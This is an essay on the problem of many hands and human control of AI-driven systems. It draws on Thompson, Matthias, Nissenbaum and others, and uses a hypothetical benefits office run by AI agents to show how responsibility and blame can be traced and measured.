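# The problem of many hands and human control of distributed automated systems

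## The problem of many hands and the idea of human control

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of finding any individual responsible for a result to which many people contributed. It is an old problem in governments, companies and hospitals, where one person drafts a rule, another approves it, several more apply it, and the harm appears only once their work is combined. With automation, a decision about a loan or a hospital bed may also pass through software from several firms and through AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps and act through tools, messages or other systems. Human control here is the idea that some person should still be in charge of what these people and systems do together.

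Someone in charge is usually in charge of a function, which is a continuing job that an organization does, such as paying invoices or dispatching ambulances, regardless of who or what carries out its parts. A person is in command of a function if they can change or stop the whole of it, understand what it can do, and answer for its results. Many people with senior job titles would not meet all three conditions.

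### Thompson's statement of the problem

The political theorist Dennis F. Thompson named the problem in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Because many officials contribute in many ways to a policy, he argued, it is difficult "even in principle" to say who is morally responsible for its outcome. Philosophers who wrote about public life had mostly worried about "dirty hands", the possibility that an office requires acts that would be wrong in private life. In a reprint of the essay, *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004), Thompson complained that their typical official was a leader who gathers the information and carries out the decision alone. A complete record of who signed what would not remove the difficulty, since somebody would still have to judge which signatures mattered and what each signatory could have known.

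One answer to the problem of many hands is to blame the person at the top, which Thompson called the hierarchical model. He thought it distorts what responsibility means, and *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) gives his reasons more fully. When a leader "takes responsibility" in a public ritual, the leader typically suffers few consequences, at least in politics, and the search for anyone else responsible often stops. Where the sanctions are real, they can fall on someone who could not have prevented the outcome.

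The other usual answer is to blame everyone, or the organization as a body. No individual then takes unfair blame, and the organization has the most money for compensation and the most power to reform. But Thompson argued in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) that if only the organization is responsible, then either all its members are equally blameworthy or all have an excuse, whatever each of them did. Individuals also still bear many of the consequences and have to carry out the reforms. Thompson does not object to fining or condemning organizations, but he objects to doing only that. His example is the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which deliberately avoided blaming individuals and wrote instead that information was not shared and analysis was not pooled. He points out that people who wanted to redesign the agencies could not learn from its report which roles to change.

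Thompson's alternative is personal responsibility, under which people are responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and neither ignorance nor compulsion excuses them. He thinks investigators can take this approach much further than they usually do. He also concedes that it has limits, because the harm from a large disaster can exceed the sum of what individuals can fairly be blamed for.

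People can share responsibility for a harm without each becoming less responsible, though the problem of many hands is easily mistaken for one of dilution. *Collective Moral Responsibility*, an article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts an example from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman in which several people push a boulder off a cliff onto a vehicle. If each person's responsibility shrank as the group grew, the pushers could reduce their guilt by recruiting a friend. This seems absurd, so Zimmerman holds nearly every participant fully responsible. His argument is persuasive when people know they are pushing a boulder, but in most cases of many hands the contributors don't know what they are contributing to. They are more like people who loosened some earth or moved a fence without knowing there was a road below.

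### Five things that "responsible" can mean

Part of the confusion comes from the word itself. Suppose a customer in a café tells the waiter about a nut allergy, orders a slice of cake, and falls ill because the cake contains ground almonds.

The baker who put the almonds in is causally responsible, because the customer would not have fallen ill without her act. She did nothing wrong, since the recipe calls for almonds and nobody told her about the allergy. The waiter, who heard the warning and didn't bother to pass it on, is responsible in the backward-looking sense, which means being rightly blamed, sanctioned or asked to answer for something that has happened. Forward-looking responsibility is the duty to see that something is done or prevented. The manager has this duty whether or not anyone falls ill, because her job includes making sure that allergy warnings reach the kitchen.

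The manager also has answerability, which means she owes the customer an explanation and justification of what happened, even if she trained the waiter well and is not to blame. Finally, legal liability is exposure to a legal penalty or a duty to compensate. A court may order the company that owns the café to pay, even if its directors have never met the waiter. Lawyers call it vicarious liability when one party has to pay for another's wrongdoing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of parents who are liable for what their young children do.

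Writers on AI classify responsibility in slightly different ways. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish culpability, which is close to backward-looking responsibility, from moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Moral accountability is answerability to other people in general, public accountability is the answerability of public bodies to citizens, and active responsibility is forward-looking. They distinguish these kinds because AI can damage each one separately. A doctor who relies on an opaque program may be unable to explain a diagnosis to the patient, even if the diagnosis is right and no one is to blame. A government office that buys in a decision system shifts discretion towards data analysts, often in private companies, whose work is harder for the public to scrutinise. An organization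 can therefore close one gap and leave the others open. Insurance, for example, settles who pays after an accident but does not provide anyone who can explain the accident or whose job it was to prevent it.

### Control, responsibility and command

Control is a condition of fair blame. On the usual philosophical view, a person can be blamed only if they knew the relevant facts, could decide freely, and had some alternative. In law, the degree of control required varies, and is roughly greater when the consequences are harsher. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), strict liability and other civil liability may require only a fairly simple causal control over events, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

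Some kinds of responsibility can be assigned by appointment. The café's owner can make the manager answerable for allergies with a single email. But if head office sets the menu, the staffing and the ordering software, the manager will be answerable for a function she cannot change, and the owner will be able to blame her when it fails. People can also have control without being answerable for the whole function. The baker has real control over the recipe, and the waiter over what he tells the kitchen, but their partial control does not put anyone in command. To be in command, one person must be able to change the whole function, understand it and be answerable for it.

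### Matthias's responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel, raised a different worry in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that the ordinary way of assigning responsibility for what machines do does not work for learning machines. Ordinarily, the manufacturer specifies in the operating manual what the machine will do in normal use. This passes control of the machine to the operator, who accepts responsibility by switching it on. If someone burns down their house with a candle that burned normally, they are at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault, because the user could not have expected that.

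A machine that keeps learning in use has no such fixed list of behaviours. Matthias imagines an adaptive elevator system that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor of an office tower, so that he misses a meeting and a lot of money is lost. The operator gave no faulty command. The manufacturer can reply that the system had changed its own parameters to suit the building's traffic, so nobody at the factory could have predicted this delay, even with a mathematical proof that average waiting times would eventually reach their minimum. The delay is also not a defect in the usual sense, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. A responsibility gap is a case like this, in which someone seems to be responsible but no person meets the conditions of responsibility.

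Matthias thinks that a human supervisor often cannot fill the gap, either because the machine has information that the supervisor lacks or because it works too fast over too many variables, as when it controls sixteen elevators in a ninety-floor building. He also discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist, which would be unnecessary if an expert were available to check every diagnosis.

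Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face the gap. This looks too strong. He allows in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevators without an adequate warning, and that concession applies more widely than he acknowledges. Although nobody could foresee the particular delay, somebody chose to install a system that was bound to cause delays of some kind, and people can be held responsible for that choice. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci classify his position as "fatalism" and note that it concerns only culpability. Part of his argument also doesn't apply to a system that stops learning before its release. The rest still does, because he held that the contents of a trained neural network remain unreadable and that testing is the only way to find out what it will do.

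Matthias's gap differs from Thompson's problem of many hands. It can arise with one manufacturer, one operator and one machine, provided that neither the manufacturer nor the operator could foresee or control what the machine did. Thompson's problem can arise without a machine, among clerks and ministers who may each understand their own task perfectly well, because so many people contribute and their knowledge is so scattered. Better records and clearer job descriptions help a great deal with many hands, but they do little in the elevator case, because even a perfect log of the elevator's learning would not identify anyone who could have foreseen the delay.

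AI tends to add both more contributors and less predictable behaviour. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a car with a driver, a manufacturer, one company that supplies the digital systems, another that supplies the machine learning, data from other people's driving, and separate public agencies for standards, traffic and licences. This network is larger than an ordinary car's, and the people and organisations involved cannot easily predict how one part of it will behave.

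AI agents can also expand the network while the work is under way. For example, a purchasing manager might ask an agent to restock a warehouse. The agent passes the search for suppliers to another company's agent, which orders from a firm the manager would never have accepted. This is a delegation chain, in which each person or AI agent hands a task, and the authority for it, to the next. Everyone in the chain can say that their part was small and that they could not have foreseen what the agents would do. These excuses support each other, because unpredictability gives each person a decent reason for not having known, and the number of people makes it unclear whose job it was to find out. Karimova and LeMay (2026) warn in *When no one is responsible* that people often blame individual leaders after major organizational failures when the problem is in many cases structural, and this applies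 to delegation chains too.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from arms control. Autonomous weapons, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments have debated them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Supporters and opponents of such weapons had both spoken of "human control" before those debates began. According to *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, the British campaign group Article 36 coined "meaningful human control" in a commentary on British military policy. By April 2016, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), states were beginning to agree that the concept should be a central point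 of the discussion.

The word "meaningful" was there to exclude cases in which a person takes part in the process but contributes no judgment. A common reassurance about automated weapons was that a person would remain "in the loop", that is, somewhere in the sequence from detection to firing. Article 36 (2014) replied with the case of a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. This person is in the loop but exercises no judgment. Two years later, Article 36 (2016) started from two premises. The first was that a weapon without any human control is broadly unacceptable, and the second was that pressing a button at a computer's prompting "without cognitive clarity or awareness" is not control in any substantive sense. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that a person may have real influence over one part of a process but none over other parts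 that matter more morally, which bears directly on the problem of many hands.

But a person who is out of the loop at the last moment may still have some control. Article 36's 2014 paper describes sensor-fused weapons, which search a chosen area and strike the first object that matches a stored profile, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. After launch the commander cannot choose the target, and a school bus might fit the profile. If the area is small and the time short, however, the commander can know fairly well what is in it, so choosing the place and time is a form of control. Some people in the debate insist on a human decision close to each attack, while others think that careful planning or reliable design can be enough. UNIDIR also noted that people were using the phrase without saying whether the control was supposed to be over the weapon, its critical functions, or each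 individual attack. The same question arises in civilian life, where a person may control each case but not the function.

Article 36's *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) lists what such control needs: predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, the possibility of timely intervention, and accountability to a certain standard. The list is useful, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that policy-makers and designers still lacked a theory from which to derive rules. They proposed two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, meant for cars and other civilian systems as well as weapons. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans and to the relevant facts. The tracing condition requires the system's behaviour to be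 traceable to at least one person who understands the system and knows that others may hold them to account for it.

### Why automation scales do not settle the matter

Engineers have a more familiar tool, a scale that rates how much one operator leaves to one machine. Scales for cars run from a driver who does everything to a vehicle that needs no driver. Each rating describes only one such pair. A function spread over many people and components contains dozens of pairs, and no average of their ratings describes the whole. Rating the car in Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's example would show how much the driver does, but not whether anyone can correct the company that supplies the machine learning. The scale also records who performs a task, which is different from who controls it. A low rating therefore does not show that human control is present, since the person at the fire button can perform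 the decisive task without being in control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that designers can and should combine high autonomy with human control and responsibility. If they are right, a high rating does not show that control is missing.

Assessing human control therefore requires asking who can change the whole function soon enough to make a difference, who understands it well enough to anticipate how it is likely to fail, and who answers for it to the people it affects. An organization can often name someone in answer to each question and still have nobody in command, because each answer names a different person.

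## Listing the people, companies and AI components behind a result

The people closest to a bad result are usually easy to find, because their names are on the letter or the form. The people who set the limits on their work are harder to find, and some may work for other companies. Anyone who wants to know who was in command therefore has to start by listing everyone and everything that shaped the result.

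### A city benefits office

A hypothetical city benefits office checks 4,000 payments a day. A software company, the integrator, has built three AI agents for the office on a model that belongs to another company, the vendor. The records agent collects information about each claimant from public registers. The scoring agent estimates the likelihood that each payment is wrong and flags those that score above a threshold. The letters agent drafts letters suspending the flagged payments and sends them in the evening.

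On a typical day the agents flag 400 cases. Four caseworkers review 100 each, which gives them 4.8 minutes a case in an eight-hour day without breaks. They reverse 8 flags, and the letters agent sends letters for the other 392 cases. The office's data lead chose the threshold, and its director set a savings target for the checks. Last month the integrator loosened the rule for matching names, because clerks often misspell names and the old rule was missing genuine matches.

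One of the 392 letters goes to a family that has done nothing wrong. The records agent has confused them with another family with a similar name and added the other family's wages to their file. They now seem to have undeclared income, so their score passes the threshold. The caseworker lets the flag stand, and the family loses its payment.

### The function, the result and the columns

The function here is checking benefit payments. If an investigator defined it as "reviewing flagged cases" instead, the list might contain only four caseworkers, because the director, the data lead and the integrator had all finished their work before any case reached a reviewer. "Checking benefit payments" also covers the 3,600 payments a day that no caseworker looks at.

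The result also needs a specific description, as Thompson advises. "The system made a mistake" is too vague to investigate. A better description is that this family lost its payment because the office counted another family's wages as theirs. "The office suspends too many people" is a different result and needs its own list, on which the threshold would probably matter more than the name rule.

Each row of the list should be a decision, because one person may take several and some have no obvious owner. The columns are the decision, who took it, when, what they knew, what they could have changed, and what record exists.

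Dates matter because the arrangement keeps changing. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, reports that constant change in the actors and data flows is one of four features that make algorithmic supply chains hard to hold to account. A description of the benefits office from two months ago would include a name rule no longer in use. The knowledge column should contain only what the person knew at the time, which is harder to stick to once everybody knows the outcome. The column for what each person could have changed separates a caseworker, who can reverse one case, from a data lead, who can move the threshold for all of them. Without a record, the row depends on the memory of someone who may have a reason to remember things differently.

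### Four levels of many hands in software

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four levels at which software has many hands. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which she wrote with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, summarises her analysis and extends it to machine learning.

The first level is the institution. Companies produce most software, and often nobody in the company is responsible for all the development decisions. At the second level, separate groups of engineers write modules and combine them with modules from other organizations. At the third level, the finished program depends on other programs, which may be unreliable or may not fit together well. At the fourth level, hardware also affects the result, and it can be hard to tell whether a fault lies in the code, the machine or the connection between them.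 Problems can occur at all four levels at once.

In the benefits office, one team at the integrator might have written the name rule and another the scoring. The scoring agent depends on output from the records agent, which depends on registers that other public bodies keep. Hardware probably matters little here, though it would matter a great deal in a car.

Nissenbaum saw many hands as one of four barriers to accountability, and the other three affect how people fill in the list. They may write "bug" where a name should go, as if software errors were outside anyone's control. They may also blame the computer, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Companies may claim strong ownership of software while refusing liability for it. Cooper and colleagues add that some suppliers refuse independent audits, citing trade secrets, which leaves the record column empty.

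Machine learning makes the first two excuses more plausible, because even a good model makes errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects tumours with 94 per cent accuracy. When it misses one, the engineers can reply that it is performing exactly as expected. But the margin of error results from human decisions, so the list needs a row for whoever decided that 94 per cent was good enough. The list can also include a row for an AI agent, since omitting it would hide a step, but that row should refer to another for the person who chose the agent's rule.

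### The machine-learning pipeline

More people contribute to a trained model than to an ordinary program. Cooper and colleagues describe a pipeline that begins when people select data and turn a general aim into a task that a model can learn. Others choose the type of model and how to train it. Developers then train many versions and keep the one that does best on some measure, such as average accuracy. Another group deploys the model and monitors it. The teams may repeat these stages several times, and a bias from the data can grow when developers choose between versions.

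At the benefits office, somebody had to turn "this payment is probably wrong" into something the scoring agent could calculate. Suppose they used past suspensions as examples of wrong payments. The agent would then tend to flag people similar to those the office used to suspend, including people whose payments it suspended by mistake. This decision is easy to miss because the person who made it may have thought of it as preparing the data.

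Developers also build on models that large companies have already trained for general use, so a component of the system is itself the work of many hands. Cooper and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to separate the maker's responsibility to state the limits of appropriate use from the user's responsibility to check that the model suits the job. They still think tracing harms through such systems is a technical challenge that people can meet, and they recommend an audit at each stage rather than only at the end.

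*No One to Blame* (2026) is more pessimistic. It sets out nine conditions under which accountability for AI "cannot be achieved", and its themes include responsibility spread across teams and across companies, and causal chains nobody can trace. I think this is too strong as a general claim about many hands. The name rule at the benefits office has an author and a date, and the integrator could find both in an afternoon. The error would be much harder to trace if it had come from inside the vendor's model.

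### Engineers who answer only for their own module

An investigator could fill in much of the list by asking contributors what they did, though many would probably leave themselves off it. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems, including employees of eight companies, researchers at three universities and contributors to six open-source projects. The participants readily agreed that AI could do harm, but almost always thought preventing it was somebody else's job.

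One researcher who had devised a general method for improving models saw no risk in it beyond the general ways of abusing machine learning. Another participant compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer's pipes ended up as gun barrels. An engineer who assembled translation demos from existing parts placed final responsibility on the client who deployed the service. The technical lead of a firm that built virtual-reality software for defence clients was much closer to the users, but was glad that program managers kept him away from them. Participants believed that control over a system's effects increases as the system gets closer to a particular use, yet even those near the end of the chain passed responsibility to others.

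Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modularity, which means dividing software into parts so that each programmer can ignore the inner workings of the others. This is a sensible way to write code, but the participants applied the same habit to the people their code affects. The interviewers also noticed that participants often used the passive voice for decisions they could have made differently, such as saying that the data "was taken from official available sources". An investigator who hears a sentence like this should ask who took the data.

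One engineer looked through a client's videos for a project the client called "object tracking" and saw garment workers working from six in the morning until nine at night. She worried that the software would report people for taking a break. Her team gave the project a low priority until the client withdrew. Widder and Nafus think she may have been the only person who inspected the footage, so it helps to ask who looked at the data as well as who approved the project.

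The sample is small, and the interviewers found some participants through their own contacts, so the study cannot show how common these attitudes are. Its findings do fit the pattern described in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020), a review of why companies' ethical principles often fail to change their practice. Engineers may see their job as the quality and safety of one product, and managers may see theirs as good products and revenue. Each can expect someone else to consider the wider effects, while the ethicists brought in to do so may have no real influence.

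Even contributors who want to help may not be able to tell the office about every risk. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons. Suppliers keep knowledge to themselves, probably to protect commercial secrets. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. A risk may also come from a combination of components and appear only when the customer starts using them. The lost payment is partly an example of the third, since the looser name rule would have done less harm if the caseworkers had had time to compare dates of birth.

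### Maps of the supply chain

A list of standard roles helps an investigator notice who is missing. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) identifies six roles in AI supply chains: infrastructure providers, data providers, model providers, intermediaries, user-facing companies, and users or consumers. This classification is based on existing datasets and information the researchers collected about technology companies and their products. It does not show how many parties a typical system involves.

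For the benefits office, these roles include the cloud company that runs the agents and the public bodies that keep the registers, both of which are easy to forget. They also include the family, because Hopkins and colleagues want to identify everyone with something at risk, and the family has the most at risk. But the family made none of the decisions, so it does not belong on a list of contributors. It belongs in what Cooper and colleagues call the "forum", a term they borrow from the political scientist Mark Bovens for the people to whom others must explain and justify themselves.

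Hopkins and colleagues also argue that AI supply chains lack the modularity that helps other industries isolate and correct a fault. This claim and Widder and Nafus's apparently opposite finding can both be true, because engineers can build the parts separately and an error in one part can still pass into the next as ordinary data. A model can also produce the same output from different inputs, so the output alone is not enough to identify its source. For example, a high score at the benefits office may mean that a family has hidden its wages or that its file contains somebody else's wages.

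In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to map the actual companies. They started with 36 providers of large general-purpose models and ran Google searches for each month since November 2022. They then used a language model to extract relationships from the resulting pages, such as who supplies, funds or owns whom. The dataset draws on more than 13,000 documents and contains about 9,700 organizations, or 4,520 after removing those that appear only once or twice. Each relationship links to its source, so readers can check the extraction.

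Someone investigating the benefits office could use the map to find out who supplies the vendor. It would be less useful for the integrator, because coverage is best around the large model providers and public documents leave out private deals. The map also covers only organizations, so it could not identify the person who changed the name rule. Some relationships are circular and have no first company to start from, for example when one company invests in another that invests in a third, which invests in the original company.

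### Decisions taken long before the event

A list can also start too late in the process and miss the people who made earlier decisions. Ekelhof (2018) argued in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* that many of the decisions that determine a strike come long before a weapon selects and attacks a target, which is the moment the debate about autonomous weapons had concentrated on. She studied NATO doctrine, took part in targeting courses and wargames, and spoke to more than fifty practitioners, including intelligence officers, commanders and legal advisers.

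Before targeting formally begins, NATO's member states approve broad sets of targets, such as air defences. The process then has six phases:

1. The commander turns the political aims into military objectives.
2. Staff study possible targets, check the intelligence and the law, and produce a ranked list for the commander's approval.
3. Specialists match each target with a weapon or a non-lethal means, and estimate the harm to civilians.
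4. The commander gives final approval and assigns the targets to units.
5. The units plan and carry out the attacks.
6. Staff assess the effects, and their findings feed into the next round.

Nobody releases a weapon until the fifth phase of targeting. Staff derive the targets from a study of the enemy's systems, which can take many months and should preferably start in peacetime. Ekelhof reports an estimate that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 per cent of the targeting work. Software that sorts or labels their images can therefore influence which targets reach the list, even though it does not release weapons and a human approves every strike. Each decision limits what people later in the process can control.

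Ekelhof's account mainly covers targets that staff prepare in advance. The same steps take much less time when a target appears suddenly, and she leaves out self-defence. Her interviewees are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check what they told her. But CNA (2018), an American research organization that analyses military operations, similarly concluded from recent battlefield experience that control over the trigger pull alone will not adequately protect civilians. Early preparation has also remained important. Israeli forces use systems that "bank" targets before a conflict and keep track of thousands of them, according to *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), a report from the British defence institute RUSI.

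The caseworker at the benefits office is in a similar position to the unit in the fifth phase. By the time she opens a file, other people have decided which cases she will see, what each file contains and how long she has.

### Where to stop

A list that reaches back this far could continue indefinitely, from the vendor to chip manufacturers and from the director to the council that created the benefit. A decision belongs on the list if someone could have made it differently while the office went on checking payments, and if doing so would have prevented the result or made it clearly less likely. The investigator follows each branch back until the decisions no longer meet this test.

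The chip manufacturer fails the test, because the family would have received the same letter with a different chip. The council's decision to create the benefit fails too, since without the benefit there would be no payments to check. The director's savings target passes if the data lead chose the threshold to meet it. Distance from the result is no reason to leave a contributor out, and neither is the contributor's own view that their work was general-purpose. If a company refuses to answer, the investigator should name it and note the refusal, because an empty cell is not evidence that no one there made a decision.

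The test also covers things that people failed to do. Nobody tried out the new name rule on the office's own cases, and a trial might well have revealed the confusion. With the remaining details filled in, the list for the lost payment looks like this:

| Decision | Who took it | When | What they knew, or what data the agent had | What they could have changed | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release a general-purpose model | Vendor | 14 months before | The model sometimes confuses similar names | The model and its warnings | Public documentation |
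| Design files that do not mark doubtful matches | Integrator | A year before | The office's specification | The design | Design documents |
| Set the savings target | Director | Eight months before | Last year's budget | The target | Budget memo |
| Assign four caseworkers to reviews | Director | Eight months before | The number of payments, but not of flags | The number of caseworkers | Staffing plan |
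| Set the scoring threshold | Data lead | Seven months before | The savings target and a trial run | The threshold | Settings entry without a reason |
| Loosen the name rule | Integrator | A month before | The old rule missed genuine matches | The rule | Change note at the integrator |
| Test the new rule on the office's cases | Nobody | Never | The integrator knew of the change; the office did not | The integrator could have run a test or told the office | None |
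| Match the two families | Records agent | That morning | Both families' names and dates of birth | Nothing beyond its rule | Agent's log |
| Flag the case | Scoring agent | That morning | The combined file | Nothing beyond its threshold | Score |
| Let the flag stand | Caseworker | That afternoon | The combined file and the draft letter | This case only | Time of the click |
| Send the letter | Letters agent | That evening | The caseworker's decision | Nothing | Copy of the letter |

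The name rule explains why this particular family suffered. The threshold and the staffing help explain why nobody caught the error, since together they left the caseworker less than five minutes for the file. Only the integrator has a record of the change to the name rule, and nobody at the office knows that record exists.

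## Testing each person's contribution, knowledge and freedom to act

The list for the lost payment has eleven rows, but being on it is not in itself a reason to blame someone. An investigator can test each person on it against Thompson's two criteria of personal responsibility. A person meets the causal criterion if their act or omission helped cause the result, and the volitional criterion if neither ignorance nor compulsion excuses them.

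The causal criterion only sets a threshold for responsibility. Knowledge and freedom come in degrees, so the volitional criterion can also make someone more or less responsible. *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity* (Dobel, 1988), a review of one of Thompson's books, quotes Thompson's description of the causal test as "deliberately weak". Many people pass a weak test, so most of the argument is then about their excuses.

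### What makes someone a cause

Under the usual test of causation, the but-for test, an act or omission is a cause if the result would not have happened without it. With the old name rule, the records agent would have kept the two families' records separate and the payment would have gone out. The engineer at the integrator who loosened the rule is therefore a cause. So is the caseworker, because the letters agent would have sent nothing if she had reversed the flag.

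A person who passes this test is one cause among many, but not necessarily the main cause or responsible for everything that followed. Thompson borrows the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between a causal factor and the factor that people single out as "the cause". Their choice depends partly on what they expect of someone in that position. An oil executive may have contributed less to a spill than the workers on the rig, but if he neglected his duty, an investigator can fairly name him as one of its most important causes. The law makes a similar distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lawyers first look for the "cause-in-fact" and then for the "proximate cause", and at this second stage they limit how far causal responsibility extends.

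The answer to a but-for question also depends on how the investigator describes the result. Suppose the result is "entitled families lose their payments". If any one person's decision were taken out of the office's past year, some entitled family would still have lost a payment for another reason, so nobody passes the test and nobody seems to have caused the result. This description is too vague because it covers many events with different causes. If the result is "this family lost its payment", several people pass the test, including the engineer and the caseworker. Thompson gives the example of the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. An investigator who asks who caused the environmental harm may find no individual, but one who asks who failed to take the usual precautions in drilling the well is more likely to find one.

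A description can also be too precise. If it includes the exact wording of the letter, whoever wrote the template counts as a cause of the result, even though a politer letter would have left the family no better off. The description should keep only the details that make the result wrong. The result can also be a pattern of decisions, which Thompson includes among the things officials can be responsible for. An investigator could therefore also ask who let the office suspend payments for a month under a rule that nobody had tested on its cases.

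### "Someone else would have done it"

Suppose the caseworker says that any of her three colleagues would have let the same flag stand. She is probably right, since they all have the same kind of file and the same 4.8 minutes. Thompson calls this the excuse from alternative cause. He thinks it is true more often in organizations than in private life, because people in organizations are often interchangeable.

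The caseworker's excuse shifts responsibility to the colleague who would have taken her place, but if he had handled the file, he could have pointed to the next colleague, and so on around the office. Anyone who accepts the excuse from one of them has to accept it from all four, and then nobody is responsible for a decision that one of them made.

The excuse also relies on the wrong comparison. If the caseworker had been off sick, a colleague would have let the suspension go ahead, but if she had reversed the flag, the family would have kept its money. The second comparison matters for her because the office employed her to reverse mistaken flags. A caseworker who says that her replacement would have done a worse job is making a different claim, because she accepts that she contributed and gives a reason for it. The investigator can check that reason by comparing her record of reversals with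 her colleagues'.

When more people act than a result requires, nobody's act passes the but-for test. *Responsibility and Blame*, by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, gives the example of a candidate who wins an election 11–0. If any one voter had switched sides, the candidate would still have won 10–1, so by this test no voter caused the victory, even though the votes together elected him.

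Thompson deals with such cases by counting an act as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of any other act sufficient for the result. The similar NESS test counts an act as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. In the election, any six votes suffice. Each voter belongs to a group of six who can elect the candidate together, and the other five could not do so without that voter, so all eleven voters are causes. Duijf (2023), in *A Logical Study of Moral Responsibility*, links both the NESS test and the but-for test to the legal theorists Hart, Honoré and Wright.

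### Degrees of responsibility

The NESS test treats a vote in a landslide and a vote in a close election alike. To capture the difference, Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of responsibility for a result as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make that person's act decisive. Someone whose act was not a cause has a degree of 0.

In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before one more switch could change the winner, so k is 5 and each voter has degree 1/6. In a 6–5 election, any one of the six winning voters could change the winner by switching, so k is 0 and each of them has degree 1. The five who voted for the loser have degree 0.

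These numbers are not shares of a total. The degrees add up to 6 for the six winning voters and to 11/6 in the 11–0 election. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a later paper on the same approach, warns that degree of responsibility does not behave like a probability, even though it lies between 0 and 1. A court could not simply use it to divide compensation among the contributors.

The measure is more useful for comparing ways of organizing a check. Suppose the benefits office gives every flagged file to two reviewers, and both approve the suspension of the family's payment. If one approval is enough to suspend it, neither approval was decisive, but each would have been if the other reviewer had refused. That takes one change, so each reviewer has degree 1/2. If the office requires both approvals, either reviewer could have prevented the suspension by refusing, so each has degree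 1.

A second reviewer therefore protects families only if the office requires both reviewers to approve stopping a payment. If one approval is enough, she only adds another way for a payment to be stopped. Chockler and Halpern suggest using their measure of responsibility to find out how well a system tolerates faults. If both approvals are required and both reviewers refuse, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 for the payment going ahead, which means that it would still go ahead if one of them approved the stop by mistake.

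The order of events can change a person's degree of responsibility. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. In a model that contains only the two throws and the broken bottle, both are causes, each with degree 1/2. If the model also includes whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy is the only cause and Billy's degree falls to 0. Suzy's degree is then 1, or 1/2 if the person building the model refuses to consider a case in which Billy, a perfect shot, throws and misses. Similarly, if the office's software suspends a payment at the first approval, a reviewer who approves an hour later has contributed nothing, so an investigator would need to know the time of both approvals.

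A low degree does not mean less fault. Zimmerman's boulder-pushers could not reduce their guilt by recruiting a friend, and a reviewer who approves a file without reading it is just as careless if her colleague didn't read it either.

The case is harder if each reviewer was certain that the other would approve, because the criteria of responsibility that Duijf compares give different answers. Under one criterion, people are responsible only if they could have made the result less likely. Where either approval is enough, a reviewer who is certain of the other's approval could not have done so, and both reviewers are excused. Under another, which Duijf takes from the philosophers Braham and van Hees, people who contributed causally are responsible unless they did what they could to make their own contribution unlikely. Either reviewer could have refused, so both are responsible. This second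 criterion is better for review work, though it may be too lenient towards a reviewer who refuses and then tells nobody that the payment is about to stop.

### "I did not know"

According to Thompson, ignorance excuses people only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive who arranges not to hear bad news has no excuse, and neither does one who neglects to find out what the job requires.

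Thompson rejects the common defence that a person could not have foreseen the particular mistake, because it is enough that they should have known mistakes of that kind were likely. An executive may not know which procedures a drilling crew will skip, but should expect it to skip some if it has strong incentives to finish quickly. Some faults are so common in organizations that any competent official should anticipate them and take precautions. Hurried reviewers approving whatever the computer proposes is surely an example. Thompson adds that the standard of negligence should depend partly on how much the outcome matters to society, and the loss of a family's income matters a lot.

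Chockler and Halpern bring in knowledge through a second measure, the degree of blame. This is a person's degree of responsibility averaged over the situations they considered possible before they acted, weighted by how probable they thought each was. In their example, only one marksman in a firing squad of ten has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. But if each marksman thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

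The same calculation applies to the caseworker. Suppose she believes that one in fifty of the flags she lets stand is wrong. If a family is entitled to its money, her choice to let the flag stand is decisive, and if it isn't, she causes no wrongful suspension. Her degree of blame for any one family is therefore only 1/50, but she lets about 98 flags stand a day. By her own estimate, she wrongly stops about two families' payments every day, and the four caseworkers together wrongly stop about eight. Anyone at the office who shares her estimate cannot plead ignorance of this kind of error, even if they know nothing about any particular family.

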